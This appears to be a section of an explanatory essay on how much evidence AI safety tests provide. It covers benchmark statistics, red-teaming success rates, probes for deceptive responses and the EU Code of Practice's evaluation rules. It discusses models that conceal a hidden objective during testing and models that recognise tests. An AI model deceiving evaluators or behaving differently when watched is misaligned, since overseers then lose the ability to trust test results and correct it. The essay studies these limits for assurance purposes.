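Kaur rejects the view that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Kaur compares two possible rates of harmful answers, one twice the other. A test that finds no harmful answers makes the higher rate less likely, but the effect is smaller when the harm is rarer. If the higher rate is one in 100, a run of 520 prompts with no harmful answers cuts the odds in its favour to about a fourteenth of what they were. If it is one in 1,000, the same result cuts the odds by less than a quarter.

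The same calculation gives the number of clean, independent trials that each claim needs:

| Claim | Harm rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clean test halves the odds of the higher rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A model with this rate has less than a 5% chance of a clean test | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| A clean test cuts the odds of the higher rate to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

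According to Kaur, the last row suits a regulator who considers both rates equally likely beforehand and thinks releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 questions, which is enough to support all three claims about common harms, but only the weakest claim about harms that occur once in 1,000 answers.

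A model that fails at the higher of these rates, once in 100 answers, should produce about five harmful answers in 520, so seeing only one is evidence for the lower rate. But one reproducible failure also proves that the model can produce the harmful output, a possibility that no number of clean tests can rule out.

Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is old and simple. The harm rates are assumptions, and the table doesn't show whether the prompts resemble real use. When Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful requests with 9,089 messages from real users, the requests in the sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Those messages came from ordinary users, so the sets might still resemble real attacks.

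Skilled red teaming can provide much stronger evidence per trial. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. For a harm that occurs once in 1,000 answers, a fixed test would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful answer to match this. But if the campaign succeeds against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, even five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one failure in the first case. Customers therefore need to know a red team's success rate on acceptable models as well as on dangerous ones.

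Measuring the first rate requires a model that is known to have the dangerous ability. The shop can do something similar by secretly putting an old fault back into the test copy. If four out of five testers find it, their failure to find anything else is some evidence that there are no other faults, but it is very little evidence if none of them find the old one.

Published results often lack basic numbers. Across nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one measurement that gave both the exact number of harmful results and the exact number of trials. In an early example, Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The company had sampled five responses per prompt but didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. Users would want to know that share because it measures how often such prompts produce a bad response.

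Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that behavioural tests, including red teaming, can show that a model has an ability and can put bounds on its bias or its resistance to specified attacks, but that no number of trials can show the absence of deception or a hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model without one. In Kaur's terms, a test that such a model always passes provides no evidence about whether it has a hidden objective.

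The argument is sound for a model that hides perfectly. Real models may hide imperfectly, so a long, varied search that finds nothing should still lower suspicion somewhat. Nobody knows by how much, because that depends on how well the model hides.

Seth and Sankarapu want developers to add evidence from inside the model. One source is a linear probe, a simple statistical test that looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity. In a study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. They would combine probes with experiments that alter parts of the network and with comparisons of the model before and after safety training. An independent verifier would reproduce the results on a fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single H100 chip, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

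They think the strongest objection to their plan is that internal evidence could be as fragile as behavioural evidence, since a probe may find a pattern unrelated to safety. They reply that three independent kinds of evidence are less likely to be wrong in the same way. If the pilot fails, they would have governments ask developers for narrower claims. They would also reconsider their position if behavioural tests began to catch hidden objectives routinely. This is a reasonable case for the voluntary trial they propose, but not yet for a legal requirement.

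The shop can't examine a rented model's internals, and its bank is unlikely to ask about hidden objectives. The shop can truthfully report which version it tested, how many independent attempts failed, and what the agent could do to a customer or the shop's money if a later attempt succeeded.

### What the EU Code asks of frontier developers

Developers of the most advanced models have less freedom over their budgets. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers them a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. It is voluntary, and its signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the few companies whose models could cause large-scale harm. CSET regards that chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may shape expectations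 elsewhere.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, sets out requirements in much the same order as the shop's plan. A developer lists risks, which must include loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It writes scenarios for each risk, gathers outside information such as incident data, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and continues to monitor the model after release. Some tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour. The Code lists red teaming as one of several example methods, so a developer doesn't have to use it for every risk. But testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the attackers in the scenarios.

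The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate time for an evaluation, for most risks and methods. It requires a team that combines technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Suitable qualifications include a PhD, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The team must also have enough computing power, engineering support and access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate.

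Independent outside evaluators must also test the model unless it is at least as safe as another that has already met the requirements, or the developer looks early enough (for example, through a public call lasting 20 business days) and can't find anyone qualified. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the developer must generally give outside evaluators free access and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

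The Code also requires developers to update the safety report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. A serious incident, a new tool or a major change in use can require an earlier update. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the developer must finish the full assessment before releasing the changed version.

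The floor depends on how strictly the Commission interprets words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026. Its first formal requests for information, on 29 August, covered independent outside evaluations among other topics, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission's AI Office has also held a workshop on who should count as a qualified and independent evaluator and published a report on it, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

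Even the 20 days given as an example would use up the shop's budget. Four people working full-time for 20 days would work 640 hours, which would cost $96,000 at $150 an hour. Covering the four compulsory risks separately would cost $384,000, not including computing or outside evaluators.

A frontier developer should also change the order. It doesn't know what a new model can do, so it should run quick capability tests during training and use the results to choose which hazards to analyse. It can also study the model's internals. It has more reason to buy outside scrutiny, because millions of people rely on its claims. An audit that compares its policies with its practices might cost $1 million or more. It can't limit the damage from a biological weapon the way the shop limits refunds, so it needs stronger evidence before release.

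With an illustrative $10 million, such a developer might spend $1 million on analysing the hazards of its test environments and its own use of the model, and $3 million on capability tests and red teaming. It might spend $2 million each on studying the model's internals, on outside assessors, and on retests and monitoring. No published study supports this exact split. A developer whose models already recognise most tests should probably move money from repeated behavioural tests to studying the models' internals and monitoring, since another thousand answers that show no problem would add little evidence.
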